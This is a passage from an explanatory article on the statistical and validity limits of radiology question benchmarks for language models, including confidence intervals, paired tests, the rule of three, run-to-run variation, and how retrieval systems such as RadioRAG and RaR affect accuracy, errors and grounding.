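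The proxy works for people partly because their abilities tend to develop together. A resident who knows that a density below 10 Hounsfield units suggests an adenoma has probably measured some adrenal nodules, whereas a model can learn the number from text without measuring any. In Harrison.ai's tests, Google's MedGemma did well at picking diagnoses from a list but very badly at describing X-rays in its own words, which hints at this gap between abilities.

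The human scores on these sets should be interpreted with similar caution. The radiologists who answered the questions for comparison also had no images, though they had trained to interpret images. A model that outscores radiologists without images shows an advantage in working from written descriptions.

### Does the test measure what a hospital needs?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe traits such as intelligence or depression. Alaa and colleagues apply it to medical benchmarks and explain what kinds of evidence would support a claim of validity.

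A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outcome that matters. Alaa and colleagues suggest matching benchmark questions to the records of similar real patients, then checking whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the patients. When the outcome comes later, as a doctor's career does after an examination, psychologists call this predictive validity. A hospital could test several models on both the 169 questions in the three radiology sets and a few hundred of its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. If the models that did better on the questions also did better on the cases, the questions would have some value as a predictor. Neither Wind and colleagues nor Farajiamiri and colleagues made this comparison.

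A test has content validity if its questions represent the whole field. A depression test with questions mostly about sleep would lack it, even if the scores happened to predict the right diagnosis. Alaa and colleagues propose checking a benchmark by comparing how often each condition appears in it with how often it appears in hospital records. The 80 RSNA questions came from recent entries in a teaching collection, to which contributors submit cases they think others can learn from. The collection is not designed to match the mix of scans in a working department.

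Weak evidence of validity is common beyond radiology. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human examinations or other existing sources, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In medicine, Alaa and colleagues reviewed the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical examinations, and 40% used real hospital data. They also checked popular medical benchmarks against clinical records and found significant gaps in validity.

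### The mix of patients

Ordinary patients may be the most important omission from the question sets. Nearly every RSNA title names an abnormality, often a rare one, whereas many real scans are normal or show something common.

Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right. For the earlier program with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, it changes greatly with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. It equals sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

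| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct positive calls | False positive calls | Positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The program is identical in all three rows. Somebody who tested it on a balanced set, with half the scans abnormal, would see nine of every ten positive calls confirmed, and might wrongly expect the same in a department where the condition is rare. Negative calls become more reliable as the condition gets rarer, rising from 90% right at a prevalence of 50% to 99.8% at 2%. A hospital can calculate these figures if it knows the program's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence among its own patients. Multiple-choice accuracy supplies none of these, and a test set with almost no healthy patients provides very little information about false alarms.

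A test with an unusual mix of cases can also penalize a tendency to choose common diagnoses, even though that tendency would often be right in an emergency department. In the *RadioRAG* study, GPT-3.5-turbo mistook epiploic appendagitis, a minor inflammation of fat beside the bowel, for diverticulitis, and a patch of dying fat near the heart for a pulmonary embolism. The case descriptions may well have ruled out both answers, but each was a much more common condition that causes similar pain.

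### The case for keeping such tests

Critics of medical benchmarks generally don't want to abolish them. Alaa and colleagues call public benchmarks indispensable and credit them with much of the progress in computer vision. The best reason for a hospital to use a knowledge test is to rule out weak models without a clinical trial. The smallest model that Wind and colleagues tested answered 37% of the 104 questions correctly without reference material, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A radiologist had already found the abnormality, described it and put the right diagnosis among four options. A hospital can reject a model for diagnostic advice if it does that badly with that much help.

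Several of the flaws described above matter less for this purpose. Contamination, helpful captions and generous marking tend to raise scores, so they make a high score less convincing and a low score more convincing. Errors in the reference answers are an exception because they can lower a good model's score. A few such errors could not explain a score of 37%, but they could easily change the ranking of models that are a point or two apart.

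Whether a diagnostic quiz is a good way to rule out models also depends on the job. A model that will only check finished reports for typing errors, or match request forms to a department's scanning protocols, may not need to recognize rare tumors, so the quiz could exclude one that would do the job well. And once every model on the shortlist scores well above the cutoff, the quiz no longer helps a department choose which one to buy.

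## How much can a test of 65 or 104 questions show?

A hospital choosing between two models whose scores differ by a few points needs to know how much of the gap is due to chance. GPT-5 answered 85 of Wind and colleagues' 104 questions correctly (82%) without reference material. On a different 104 questions of the same kind, it might easily have answered 80 or 90 correctly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a very large, imaginary pool of similar questions. A buyer wants to know the model's accuracy on the whole pool, which the benchmark score only estimates.

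### The interval around a score

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to the next. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPT-5's standard error is √(0.817 × 0.183 / 104), or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 74% to 89%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

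The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, or 416 instead of 104. With 65 questions, the same score would have a margin of about 9 points either way.

When GPT-5 read the reports from the multi-step retrieval system before answering, it got 92 of the 104 questions right, or 88%. The formula gives an interval of 82% to 95%. Wind and colleagues report 82% to 94% because they used bootstrapping, in which a computer draws 104 questions from the original set 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies.

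Both methods slightly overstate the certainty of results from tests this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short. They recommend the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate a little toward 50%, or a Bayesian one. For GPT-5's 85 correct answers out of 104, the Wilson interval is 73% to 88%, so the choice of formula matters much less than the small number of questions.

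### The same questions answered twice

GPT-5's two intervals, 74% to 89% and 82% to 94%, overlap. If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, a gap of seven correct answers would have a P value of about 0.17, above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect.

But the two scores came from the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question shows what retrieval changed. Wind and colleagues report that GPT-5 went from wrong to right on seven questions. Its total also rose by seven, so it can't have gone from right to wrong on any.

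McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the outcome changed. It leaves out the 85 that GPT-5 got right both times and the 12 it got wrong both times, because they don't favor either method. If retrieval made no difference, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of all seven going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

The number of answers that changed in each direction matters more than the net gain. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small model tuned for medicine, gained eight correct answers overall, while GPT-5 gained seven. Llama3-Med42-8B corrected 17 wrong answers but missed nine questions it had previously answered correctly, and the same test gives a P value of about 0.17. A hospital would probably still want to know about the nine new errors, so researchers should publish both counts along with the totals.

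### Twenty-five models at once

Wind and colleagues ran this test on 25 models. If retrieval had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would still be 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵). They therefore corrected the P values to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results called significant.

The correction sorts the P values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, and divides it by its place in the list. GPT-5's P value of 0.0156 was the fourth smallest of 25, so it becomes 0.0156 × 25 / 4 = 0.0975, which the published table gives as 0.097. Only two models, both small, still had P values below 0.05 after the correction.

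| Model | Correct without reference material (95% interval) | Correct with conventional retrieval | Correct with multi-step retrieval (95% interval) | Corrected P, none vs multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 (78–92%) | 88 | 91 (81–93%) | 0.781 |
| GPT-5 | 85 (74–89%) | 83 | 92 (82–94%) | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85 (74–89%) | 82 | 83 (72–88%) | 0.859 |
| Qwen 3-235B | 85 (74–89%) | 87 | 86 (75–89%) | 0.999 |
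| DeepSeek R1-70B | 81 (70–86%) | 79 | 83 (72–88%) | 0.859 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 (67–84%) | 83 | 89 (78–92%) | 0.106 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 79 (67–84%) | 76 | 86 (75–89%) | 0.212 |
| Llama4 Scout | 79 (67–85%) | 83 | 84 (73–88%) | 0.392 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79 (67–84%) | 79 | 80 (69–85%) | 0.999 |
| Mistral Large | 75 (63–81%) | 77 | 84 (72–88%) | 0.146 |
| Llama3-Med42-70B | 75 (63–80%) | 78 | 82 (71–87%) | 0.263 |
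| MedGemma-27B | 74 (62–79%) | 78 | 84 (73–88%) | 0.146 |
| Qwen 2.5-70B | 73 (62–79%) | 76 | 81 (70–86%) | 0.185 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 71 (59–77%) | 69 | 75 (63–81%) | 0.752 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 70 (58–77%) | 70 | 78 (66–84%) | 0.263 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 69 (57–75%) | 76 | 79 (68–84%) | 0.157 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68 (57–75%) | 69 | 79 (67–85%) | 0.157 |
| Llama3.3-8B | 65 (53–71%) | 66 | 68 (57–74%) | 0.807 |
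| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59 (47–66%) | 64 | 71 (60–77%) | 0.146 |
| MedGemma-4B | 58 (46–65%) | 54 | 69 (57–75%) | 0.157 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57 (45–64%) | 61 | 74 (62–80%) | 0.041 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 56 (44–63%) | 55 | 68 (56–74%) | 0.146 |
| Ministral-8B | 49 (38–57%) | 53 | 69 (57–76%) | 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48 (37–56%) | 55 | 64 (52–71%) | 0.094 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 38 (27–46%) | 48 | 43 (32–52%) | 0.726 |

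A corrected P value of 0.097 doesn't mean that retrieval failed to help GPT-5. The uncorrected value of 0.016 would be fair to use if the plan from the start had been to test only GPT-5. But a reader who picks GPT-5 out of a table of 25 models needs the corrected value, because one of the 25 was likely to stand out by chance.

The caution was justified. Farajiamiri and colleagues combined the 104 questions with the 65 from Munich. On all 169, GPT-5 went from 142 correct to 147, with a corrected P value of 0.402. Subtracting the earlier totals shows that it fell from 57 to 55 on the Munich questions. Wind and colleagues report that three of its answers on that set changed from wrong to right, so five must have changed from right to wrong.

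The table is also a poor guide to which model is best. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models each answer the same questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. By this rule, a gap between models near 82% on 104 questions has to reach about seven points, or eight questions, to be significant. Without reference material, o3 leads the three models tied for second by only four questions. Wang's data come mostly from benchmarks in areas such as coding and mathematics, so the rule may be less accurate for radiology, but it would have to overstate the standard error by a factor of two for o3's lead to be significant.

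### What the pooled result covers

With multi-step retrieval, 24 of the 25 models scored higher, and the average gain across all 25 was 7.5 points. Only two models improved significantly on their own, because most of the individual tests were too weak to detect a gain of that size. The evidence for the whole group was much stronger (Wind and colleagues report P = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷), because so many models would hardly ever improve together by chance.

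The pooled P value comes from a paired t-test, which compares the average gain with the spread of gains across the models. Its data points are the 25 models, not the 104 questions. It is therefore strong evidence that another model of a similar kind would also do better, on average, on these questions when given these reports. The evidence is slightly weaker than the P value suggests, because the models aren't fully independent. For example, five are different sizes of Qwen 2.5.

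The t-test provides much less evidence about new questions. All 25 models answered the same 104 questions and read the same retrieved report for each one. If the search happened to find unusually helpful articles for ten of the questions, all 25 scores would rise, and this would count as 25 separate confirmations in the t-test. Adding another 100 models wouldn't help, because they would answer the same questions using the same reports.

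The comparison with a human has a similar weakness. Only one radiologist answered the 104 questions unaided, scoring 51%, with an interval of 41% to 62%. That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of radiologist, and we can't estimate from one radiologist how much another's score would have differed.

Wind and colleagues also ran the pooled test on groups of models, but the data don't settle whether the largest models benefit. The six largest gained 3.0 points on average (P = 0.147), and the authors describe this group as having minimal or no gains. The 95% interval for that average, calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5, which includes the average gain for all 25 models. A supplementary note errs in the opposite direction, attributing the lack of significance in such groups to small samples "rather than the absence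 of true effect". On the Munich questions, the largest models lost 0.17 points on average.

### Five right out of five

Radiology departments often want to know how well a model does in one subspecialty. The 104 questions include 35 on CT but only nine on emergency radiology and eight on children. If a model gets 28 of the 35 CT questions right, its score of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

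Perfect scores are common in small groups of questions and are weak evidence of high accuracy. If a model gets five out of five, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The lower limit of an exact interval is the lowest true accuracy that could plausibly produce the result. A model with a true accuracy of 48% would get all five right about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so the lower limit is 48%. The Wilson formula gives 57%, because approximations diverge with so few questions, but by either method a perfect score is compatible with a model that misses more than four questions in ten. Getting eight out of eight raises the exact limit only to 63%.

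Subgroup scores can rest on too few questions to show where a model is weak. In *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, GPT-4 correctly answered 19 of 21 genitourinary questions (90%) and 10 of 15 digestive questions (67%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts from separate sets of questions, gives a P value of about 0.10 for this difference. The paper reports seven or more such categories, and a gap this size isn't surprising among that many comparisons, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 was weak on the digestive system.

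Splitting the 104 questions also reduces precision. A radiologist judged the retrieved report clinically relevant for 48 of them. On those 48, the average gain from multi-step retrieval was 13 points, compared with 8 on the full set, but the number of individual models with a significant gain fell from two to none. MedGemma-27B went from 35 correct answers to 45, but its corrected P value was 0.122.

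### No serious errors in 104 cases

When judging safety, a hospital may care more about rare, dangerous mistakes than about average accuracy. If a model answers 104 questions and reviewers find no serious errors, the observed rate of serious errors is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If the true rate of serious errors is *r* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this probability is 5%:

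(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. A clean record on 104 cases still allows a serious error rate of 2.9%, and on the 65 Munich questions it would allow 4.6%. A department that put 200 scans a day through a system with an error rate of 2.9% would have nearly six serious errors a day. (The rule leaves a 5% chance of missing a higher rate, while the calculation for five questions left 2.5%. On the same terms as the rule, the limit for five out of five would be 55% instead of 48%.)

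Supporting a claim that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, because 3 / *n* has to be at most 0.001. If one serious error occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,700. The general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* allows other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for 104 cases without a serious error rises to about 4.4%.

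Drug safety specialists have long faced this problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their use of the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk, including for subgroups such as older patients. If a model answered eight pediatric questions without error, an exact calculation would put the upper limit on its error rate at 31%, so a benchmark of this size shows almost nothing about rare errors in children.

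The cases also have to be independent. Ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases if a model that misreads the first is likely to misread the rest. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions.

### The same question on another day

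The only source of luck considered so far is the choice of questions. A model may also change its answers from one run to the next, as the repeated Turkish and Japanese tests showed. Wang calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. Their variances (squared standard errors) add up to the total variance.

A model's total score usually doesn't show how many of its answers change when the test is repeated. *Performance of large language models* tested three models five times on 335 questions about radiation and cancer biology. GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 each time, but it changed its answers to 21% to 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in ten runs of 1,273 medical questions. At a medium temperature, one small medical model's accuracy varied by less than a percentage point, but by the paper's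 measure its answers were consistent on only about 60% of the questions.

Larger models can be much more consistent. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* reports that on 176 questions from a Spanish medical examination, GPT-4o gave the same answer in two runs 97.7% of the time and o1 96.6%. But consistency varies by model and by test, so researchers have to measure it each time, and often they still don't. For example, *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment*, a letter published in November 2026 by Yang, Meng and Shen, points out that a study comparing ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking with experts had not tested whether the model would repeat its assessments.

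Wind and colleagues tried to avoid variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, reports that this greatly reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, and that some reasoning models don't accept the setting.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the score more precise, either. Suppose that at a normal temperature, a model would get one borderline question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero it always gives its most likely answer, so it may get the first right and the second wrong in every run. The runs then agree, but the score depends more on which borderline questions are in the test. Miller gives a true-or-false example in which setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. He recommends leaving the temperature unchanged and averaging several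 answers to each question.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* tested ChatGPT-4 on cases from the American medical licensing examination using five styles of prompt. For four of the five, its correct diagnoses were no more repeatable than its incorrect ones, so a doctor who asks twice and gets the same diagnosis has little more reason to trust it.

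### What better designs recover

A small test can still detect a large difference between models. Toyama and colleagues used only 103 questions, yet GPT-4's 24-point lead over ChatGPT was significant at P < 0.001. Pairing uses answers that the researchers already have, so it requires no further testing.

Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is

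δ = 2.8 × √(*v* / *n*)

where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. In his example, which assumes that the models tend to find the same questions hard and that there is no variation between runs, *v* is 1/9. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes nearly 1,000 questions. With the same assumptions, 65 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, 104 questions a gap of about 9, and all 169 a gap of about 7.

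Variation between runs makes gaps between models even harder to detect, but averaging repeated runs can remove much of this added noise. With the level of variation that Miller uses in another example, a single run of 104 questions could detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, and averaging ten runs would lower this to about 10. Wang found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, variation between runs usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, averaging runs cut the smallest significant difference between typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

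Pooling question sets made gains easier to detect in radiology too. When Farajiamiri and colleagues combined the two sets, 11 of their 34 models improved significantly with retrieval. Eight of those 11 were among the original 25 models, only two of which had improved significantly on the 104 questions alone.

They also ran a test that treated each question as a data point, which the earlier pooled test did not. For each of the 169 questions, they calculated the share of models that answered correctly, and the average share rose from 74% to 81% with retrieval. Their P value, 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, is identical to the one they report for another measure, so one of the two may be a copying error. Even if this one is wrong, the effect size they report would be significant with 169 questions. The average benefit of retrieval therefore probably extends to new questions, if they are written in the same way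 and the retrieval system works as well on them.

That condition limits every calculation above. Averaging more runs reduces only the variation between runs, and the noise from having just 104 questions remains. Adding questions reduces that noise, but the interval still applies only to the pool the questions came from. Another thousand cases from a teaching collection would give a precise estimate of accuracy on teaching cases. If a model does 10 points worse on a hospital's own requests and reports, the narrower interval would exclude the accuracy the hospital will get.

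## Does looking up reference material make the answers reliable?

Multi-step retrieval raised the scores of 24 of the 25 models that Wind and colleagues tested. A hospital considering a retrieval-based product would also want to know whether the answers come from the retrieved text. If they do, a radiologist can check a suggestion by reading its source, and the hospital can fix errors by correcting that source. If the model answers from memory instead, the citations give false reassurance because the answer isn't based on the cited text.

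### RadioRAG: one round of searching

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues built RadioRAG for open-ended questions, and Wind and colleagues later used it as their conventional retrieval system. RadioRAG collects five Radiopaedia articles for each key phrase in the question, up to 25 in all. It splits them into chunks that overlap by 200 tokens, so that a passage cut off at the end of one chunk continues in the next. It then selects three chunks by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and prompts the model to answer in one sentence using these chunks or reply that it doesn't know.

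This worked well for the question about the six-year-old boy with a liver mass. The key phrases were vague ("fever", "weight loss", "constipation", "ultrasound-guided biopsy" and "liver mass"), but one of the 25 articles was about the rare cancer he had. Four of the six models misdiagnosed him without retrieval, and all six diagnosed him correctly with it.

Retrieval made two models' answers worse on the question about the boy with nosebleeds, which shows that the chunk most similar to a question doesn't always help to answer it. The question mentions scoliosis three times and the lung nodule once, and the software retrieved a passage on the causes of scoliosis. Without retrieval, GPT-4 and Llama3-70B had each named an inherited disorder that fit the case. With the passage, GPT-4 replied that the text did not provide enough information, and Llama3-70B switched to neurofibromatosis, a different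 genetic disorder.

On the 80 published cases, the gain from looking up reference material ranged from zero additional correct answers for Mistral-7B to nine for Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4, the strongest model, gained one.

### RaR: a report on every option

Wind and colleagues call their multi-step system Radiology Retrieval and Reasoning, or RaR. Mistral Large first condenses the question about the tumor in the left atrium into a line of key clinical details. A supervisor module then plans the report and assigns each of the four answer options to a separate research module.

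The research module searches Radiopaedia for the name of its option, then for the name plus details from the question, such as the position of the mass. If the results are poor, it simplifies the terms or tries synonyms. After four unsuccessful attempts, it records that it found too little evidence. It then writes up the points for and against its option, with links to the articles. The supervisor joins the four sections and adds an introduction and a conclusion that compares the options without recommending one.

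GPT-4o-mini runs the supervisor and research modules, so every model under test reads the same report before choosing an answer. This makes the comparison fair, but as Wind and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison measures how well a model uses a report that another model prepared. It doesn't measure how well the model would search on its own.

RaR also has the advantage of searching for the names of the candidate diagnoses, one of which is always right, whereas the conventional system takes its search terms from the question. The article on cardiac myxoma is much easier to find by searching for "cardiac myxoma" than by searching for a mass in the left atrium. This advantage, which has little to do with working in several steps, may partly explain why RaR averaged 75% and conventional retrieval 69%. A cleaner test would let the conventional system search for the candidate diagnoses too.

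In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, the published version of their study, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) later tested 15 models unaided, with conventional retrieval, and with RaR's reports. Conventional retrieval raised the average share of models answering a question correctly by 2 percentage points, which could be chance (P = 0.092). The reports added another 3 points (P = 0.003). They credit the way the reports organize the evidence, but if the conventional system again searched without the answer options, better searching could explain the additional gain equally well.

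### What the audit found

RaR produced a report for each of the 104 questions. A board-certified radiologist with seven years' experience read the reports and judged 48 of them (46%) clinically relevant. The radiologist also checked the models' answers. On average, models answered about 9% of the questions incorrectly even though the report was relevant, ranging from 2% for o3 to 26% for the smallest model. They answered an average of 37% of the questions correctly even though the report was irrelevant.

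Both percentages are shares of all 104 questions, which makes the first look better than it is. Only 48 questions had relevant text, and the average model got about one in five of those wrong. Wind and colleagues call these errors hallucinations and write that RaR reduced hallucinations. But they define a hallucination as a wrong answer given despite relevant text, so there is no hallucination rate without retrieval for comparison. Their tables do show that errors on those 48 questions fell from about 31% without retrieval to about 20% with it.

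The 37% is a bigger problem for the claim that RaR grounds its answers in sources. The average model got 75% of the questions right, so about half of its correct answers came with text that the radiologist judged irrelevant. For example, one question asked about very dense material in the lung arteries of a patient who had undergone vertebroplasty, an injection of cement into a damaged vertebra. All the models correctly answered that cement had traveled to the lungs, even though the retrieved text was irrelevant. Wind and colleagues compare this to taking an open-book test without consulting the book.

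Answering from memory is useful when a search fails, but it makes the citations less informative. A radiologist who followed the links cited for a correct answer would often find little support for it, and the next answer from memory might be wrong. Even when the text was relevant, the answer may not have depended on it, because the average model answered 69% of those 48 questions correctly without any text.

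Retrieval also caused errors. Wind and colleagues report that RaR corrected answers to 14.3% of the questions on average. The average net gain was 7.5 points, so RaR must also have changed about 7% of the answers from right to wrong, or roughly one new error for every two corrections.

### How much the audit depends on one person's definition

The radiologist counted a report as relevant only if it contained nothing incorrect or off-topic, which is a demanding standard for a report that covers four diagnoses. For example, one report for a question about a pulmonary embolism discussed strain on the right side of the heart, which was pertinent, but also included unrelated descriptions of the heart. Another auditor might have found that report useful.

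A looser standard would count more reports as relevant. The 37% could then only fall, and the 9% could only rise, because any wrong answers to the reclassified questions would become errors despite relevant text. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues apparently used a looser standard when they reviewed the articles RadioRAG found. They judged the articles relevant for 78 of the same 104 questions, even though RadioRAG is the simpler system.

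The scores also suggest that some of the reports the radiologist judged irrelevant helped. On the 56 questions with such reports, average accuracy calculated from the published counts rose from 66% to 70%. On the 48 questions with relevant reports, it rose by about 12 points (Wind and colleagues give 13). More than a quarter of the total gain therefore came from questions with reports judged irrelevant. Some of those reports probably contained a useful passage among the off-topic ones, though chance could also explain part of the 4-point rise.

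The radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for 74% of the 65 Munich questions. Models answered wrongly despite relevant text on 9% of the questions and correctly despite irrelevant text on 23.5%. Wind and colleagues suggest that exam-style wording makes the right articles easier to find. If so, the right articles might be harder to find from the short and often incomplete requests that hospitals send.

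No second auditor checked these judgments, so nobody knows how often two radiologists would have agreed. A hospital repeating the audit should have two people rate each text independently. They could use three grades, such as "supports the answer", "partly useful" and "unrelated", to avoid rejecting a good text because of one irrelevant paragraph.

### The same reports in a radiologist's hands

The radiologist who did the audit also answered the questions, getting 53 of the 104 right (51%) unaided and without images. With RaR's reports, the score rose to 71 (68%, P = 0.010). On the Munich questions, the score rose from 74% to 85% with the reports, but this increase could be due to chance (P = 0.065).

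The 17-point improvement is more than twice the models' average improvement, and it is the best evidence that RaR finds useful material. It also suggests a simpler product that compiles the reference pages and leaves the answer to the radiologist.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The round with reports always came second, so part of the improvement may come from answering the same questions a second time. It is also unclear how much the radiologist knew about the correct answers by then. Wind and colleagues say they hid the reference answers from this radiologist until the paper was submitted, but the audit involved judging whether the models' answers were correct. They don't explain how both were possible, or whether the audit came before the second round.

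Seventeen of the 25 models scored significantly higher than a practicing radiologist when both answered unaided, but only GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3 did when both had the reports. On the Munich questions, the number of models with a significant lead fell from seven to zero, although a test of 65 questions could easily miss a real difference. Much of the models' lead therefore came from recalling facts that a radiologist could look up. Radiologists can use reference sites at work, so a closed-book test puts them at a disadvantage they don't normally face.

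Scores also vary between radiologists. In the RadioRAG study, a different radiologist, with nine years' experience, answered open-ended versions of the same 104 questions and got 65 right, 12 more than the first radiologist got unaided, despite having no options to choose from.

### The cost in time

RaR raised the average time per question from 54 seconds to 324. Preparing the report took about 100 of the extra seconds, and answering with a much longer prompt took the rest. At 200 questions a day, the extra time would total 15 hours of computing. A department could run several questions at once, or start before the radiologist opens the case, but Wind and colleagues are unsure whether the system is practical when a diagnosis is urgent.

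The averages hide very different bargains:

| Model | Unaided: correct of 104 | Unaided: seconds per question | With RaR: correct of 104 | With RaR: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 70 | 1.4 | 78 | 108 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 44 | 84 | 370 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 81 | 151 | 83 | 283 |
| Qwen 3-235B | 85 | 97 | 86 | 1,703 |

With RaR, Qwen 3-235B took almost 27 minutes longer per question and got one more question right. Without RaR, it was slightly faster than Llama3-Med42-8B with RaR and got seven more questions right. A hospital that can run the larger model may do better using it without RaR. The case for RaR is stronger for a hospital whose own computers can only run a small model.

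These times depend heavily on the setup. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 locally run models with RaR reports prepared in advance. The models averaged 18 seconds per question unaided and 20 with a report. A hospital could prepare such material for common questions, but not for an unusual case that has just arrived.

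On all 169 questions, Farajiamiri and colleagues found that retrieval significantly improved the scores of two newer flagship models, although the largest models' small gains in 2025 had suggested that strong models had little to gain from Radiopaedia. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 138 correct answers to 154, and GPT-5.2 from 134 to 147. Others barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained four, and the older DeepSeek-R1 lost six. GPT-5.2 got eight fewer answers right than its predecessor GPT-5 without the report and the same number with it, so in that case the report made up for a weaker unaided score. A hospital can't assume from a model's size or age that retrieval will help it.

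### When the text is better, and when it is wrong

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues also varied the quality of the text. They used 200 questions, including the earlier 169, and had a radiologist label a wrong option as high-risk if it could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. The table gives averages for the 34 models as percentages of all questions. The last column covers high-risk errors that a model made consistently when asked the same question several times.

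| Text given to the model | Correct | High-risk errors | Consistently repeated high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Conventional retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| RaR report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

RaR again had higher accuracy than conventional retrieval, but it did not make fewer high-risk errors (10.3% versus 9.6%). The difference is only one or two questions, which is too small to show that RaR is more dangerous. Still, a hospital can't assume that a more accurate system will make fewer harmful errors.

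The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so a real search is unlikely to reach 94.1% accuracy. Still, the result suggests that most models can use good text when they get it, and that finding it is the harder problem. Filling the prompt with as many retrieved passages as would fit gave an accuracy of 74.0%, almost the same as providing no text at all.

RadioRAG, RaR and both of these 2026 studies come from overlapping teams that share questions and software, so they don't independently confirm one another. Other groups have also found gains, mostly with narrower sources. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input* (2026), searching 32 Japanese radiotherapy textbooks and guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Japanese board examination for radiologists from 74.9% to 82.1%. Juntendo University reports that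 retrieval made a locally run model safer, more accurate and faster in the study of contrast media advice mentioned earlier. A limited set of guidelines covers contrast media, which probably makes the right passage easier to find than in open-ended diagnosis. These results are difficult to compare because researchers evaluate retrieval systems in health care in very different ways, as Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*.

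Retrieval can do much more damage when a model writes a report instead of choosing an option. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose vision-language model, on 100 chest X-ray studies, with and without reports from other X-rays. They scored the findings in its drafts against the real reports on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.20 from the images alone and 0.40 with relevant reports, but only 0.04 with reports that didn't match the case. Even with relevant reports, 95% of the drafts contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the real report.

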